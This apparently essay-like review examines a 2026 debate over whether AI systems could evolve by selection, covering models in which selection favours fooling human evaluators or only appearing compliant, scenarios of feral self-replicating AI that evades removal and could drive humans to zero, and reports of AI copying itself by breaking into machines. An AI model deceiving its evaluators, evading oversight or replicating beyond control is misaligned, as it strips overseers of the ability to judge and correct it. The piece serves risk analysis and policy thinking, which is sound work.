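An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation risks being circular, because a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

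Selection can favour deceptive behaviour without any motive to deceive. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, modelled AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each design's descendants receive. A design's fitness is the amount its descendants receive. If both real ability and fooling human evaluators increase fitness, selection favours both traits.

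Suppose that an accurately rated design receives 10 units of computing power for its ability, while another receives 9 for its ability and 3 more because evaluators overrate it. If both produce exact copies in proportion to their computing power, the ratio of overrated to accurately rated designs rises by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the overrated design is more than ten times as common after 13 generations. This can happen without the design having any wish to survive, as long as the feature that misleads evaluators is heritable.

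Harris's result assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every design has some minimum chance of producing a line of copies like itself. Without such assumptions, fitness can fall over time. Harris suggests that objective tests would be safer than human judgement. That may help, but Ofria's test in Avida was automatic, and organisms still evolved ways to get past it.

Boudry sees little sign of selection for deception in practice, because companies retrain models that deceive and newer models do better on alignment tests. But if developers select models by their test scores, rising scores could reflect better behaviour, a greater ability to pass tests, or both. Boudry also argues that apparent deception comes from training on human writing, which contains plenty of deceit, and that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations.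 None of the evidence in the exchange shows that this has happened.

### When selection favours helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that depend on people but whose reproduction people do not fully control. Each copy of a system either helps people, which reduces its own replication, or devotes everything to replicating. If help merely makes humanity better off, rival AI systems share the benefit without replicating any less, so selection does not favour helping.

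Copies of an AI can benefit from helping people when the copies are likely to fail together, for example because they share weights or infrastructure. After such a failure, people may restore the copies that helped them.

This works only if people can tell which copies have helped and if AI systems cannot easily restore themselves. In one illustration, Lo and Zhao use a 2% chance of a shared failure in each generation and a 10% cost of helping. With these values, and if people offer nothing except restoration, their formulas give the following limits:

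- On a scale where 0.5 means restoring copies indiscriminately and 1 means perfect targeting, people's accuracy must exceed about 0.86 for selection to favour any help.
- Even with perfect targeting, selection stops favouring help once the systems' capacity to restore themselves exceeds about a fifth of the capacity people provide.
- In the best case, selection favours helping only 20% of the time.

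The numbers in the model are not measurements, but it shows why AI that depends on people need not be helpful. It also qualifies the domestication argument, because dog breeders can usually see which dogs bite, whereas Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour evasion or the appearance of compliance. Helpful behaviour established under human control may also erode after that control ends.

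### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects they would be very hard to eliminate, since each attempt would favour the systems best able to evade it. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

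He doubts this would end in catastrophe. Defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects a similar arms race, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down feral ones.

Neither comparison is very reassuring. People write nearly all new computer viruses, and Boudry and Friederich themselves describe most viruses as replicating without any source of variation, so the record of malware is weak evidence about an opponent that evolves. And parasites did destroy their hosts in many of Barricelli's runs and in early versions of Stringmol.

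A parasite that destroys all its hosts also destroys itself, but a competitor for the same resources can survive the destruction of its rivals. Lo and Zhao's model includes a similar distinction. In it, AI systems that rely entirely on people to restore them cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers fall as people become less able to restore them. Systems that can restore themselves and grow fast enough without people can drive the human population to zero under some conditions.

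Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems that went feral might plan their own evolution rather than undergo blind selection. Tierra would then be a poor guide to the result, which would depend on the systems' aims and how well they could carry them out.

### Rare failures and precaution

Boudry published a short version of his case in PNAS in July 2026. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that even careful breeding could go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

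A failure that happens once in a million uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, yet would happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Boudry responds that people have always bred animals by their visible traits, without understanding the underlying biology. But breeders did not put identical copies of one dog into millions of homes. Rare failures are a serious problem whether or not AI systems evolve, and evolution makes the problem worse only if a failure lets a system start reproducing outside human control.

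Müller and colleagues describe deception as one route to that outcome. A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it become able to replicate with heritable differences. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other machines. These experiments make the route more plausible but don't show that a system has gained lasting reproductive freedom by deceiving people.

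In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, as stated in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration: a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that society should prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry objects that precaution can do harm by delaying useful technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He accepts, however, that the case for precaution is stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution can justify acting on an uncertain risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is likely. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would be much less burdensome than central control over every copy of every model, so the same uncertainty may justify the ban but not central control.

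### From scenarios to thresholds

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful to regulators only if they can tell which situation an AI system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers check for five properties:

- the system can replicate or start new instances by itself;
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and can pass to later versions;
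- the system can produce variation, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
- something selects among the variants, such as rewards, market success or the ability to avoid removal;
- the system has access to an environment through browsers, cloud services, robots or other means.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and merged models. Before releasing a system, developers would have to take steps such as preventing it from acquiring cloud computing by itself and testing whether they can still shut it down in unfamiliar circumstances.

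This would make the dispute easier to settle, because investigators could check each property separately. However, Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds, and many ordinary AI products already have some of the properties. One useful measure would be the average number of working copies a system leaves before somebody removes it. Measuring this would require tests in which people try to find and remove the copies, as well as tests of whether a system can copy itself.

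### What Tierra can support

Tierra is good evidence that exploitation doesn't require a goal or a mind once reproduction is uncontrolled and others' resources are available. If AI systems reproduced without control and could use other people's computers, money or accounts, those that took more resources might spread in the same way.

Access to other people's resources is the easier condition to meet. Lo and Zhao describe an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion is evidence of such access, but not of an evolving population. Tierra is not evidence that AI systems meet the conditions for evolution either, because Ray built it to meet them from the start.

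Tierra's programs often became shorter, and its parasites tended to disappear as the programs shrank, so Tierra does not show that uncontrolled evolution makes replicators steadily more capable. Feral AI systems might likewise lose abilities that made them take more time or resources to copy. They could still be dangerous, because they would start out far more capable than Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor.

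Tierra is an even weaker guide to how fast AI could evolve, because its organisms changed through random errors and accidental mixing of code, whereas AI systems can learn and make deliberate edits. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three mechanisms: selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and a process in which agents also generate and test variants of themselves.

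In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. A lineage does best in the long run if its members choose each action as often as it succeeds. If one action succeeds 80% of the time, a lineage that chooses it 80% of the time grows about 1.21 times as fast, on average, as one that chooses it half the time. If the faster lineage starts with one member for every million in the other, it catches up in about 72 generations.

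Inherited learning lets existing lineages improve directly, so there is no need to wait for a rare lineage to spread. When learning works well enough, testing many variants is faster still. But if the test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants only makes agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

The model measures time in generations. A generation could last minutes when an agent rewrites its own prompt, or months when a company trains a new model. The model therefore ranks the mechanisms by speed but cannot predict how quickly a feral population of AI systems would change.
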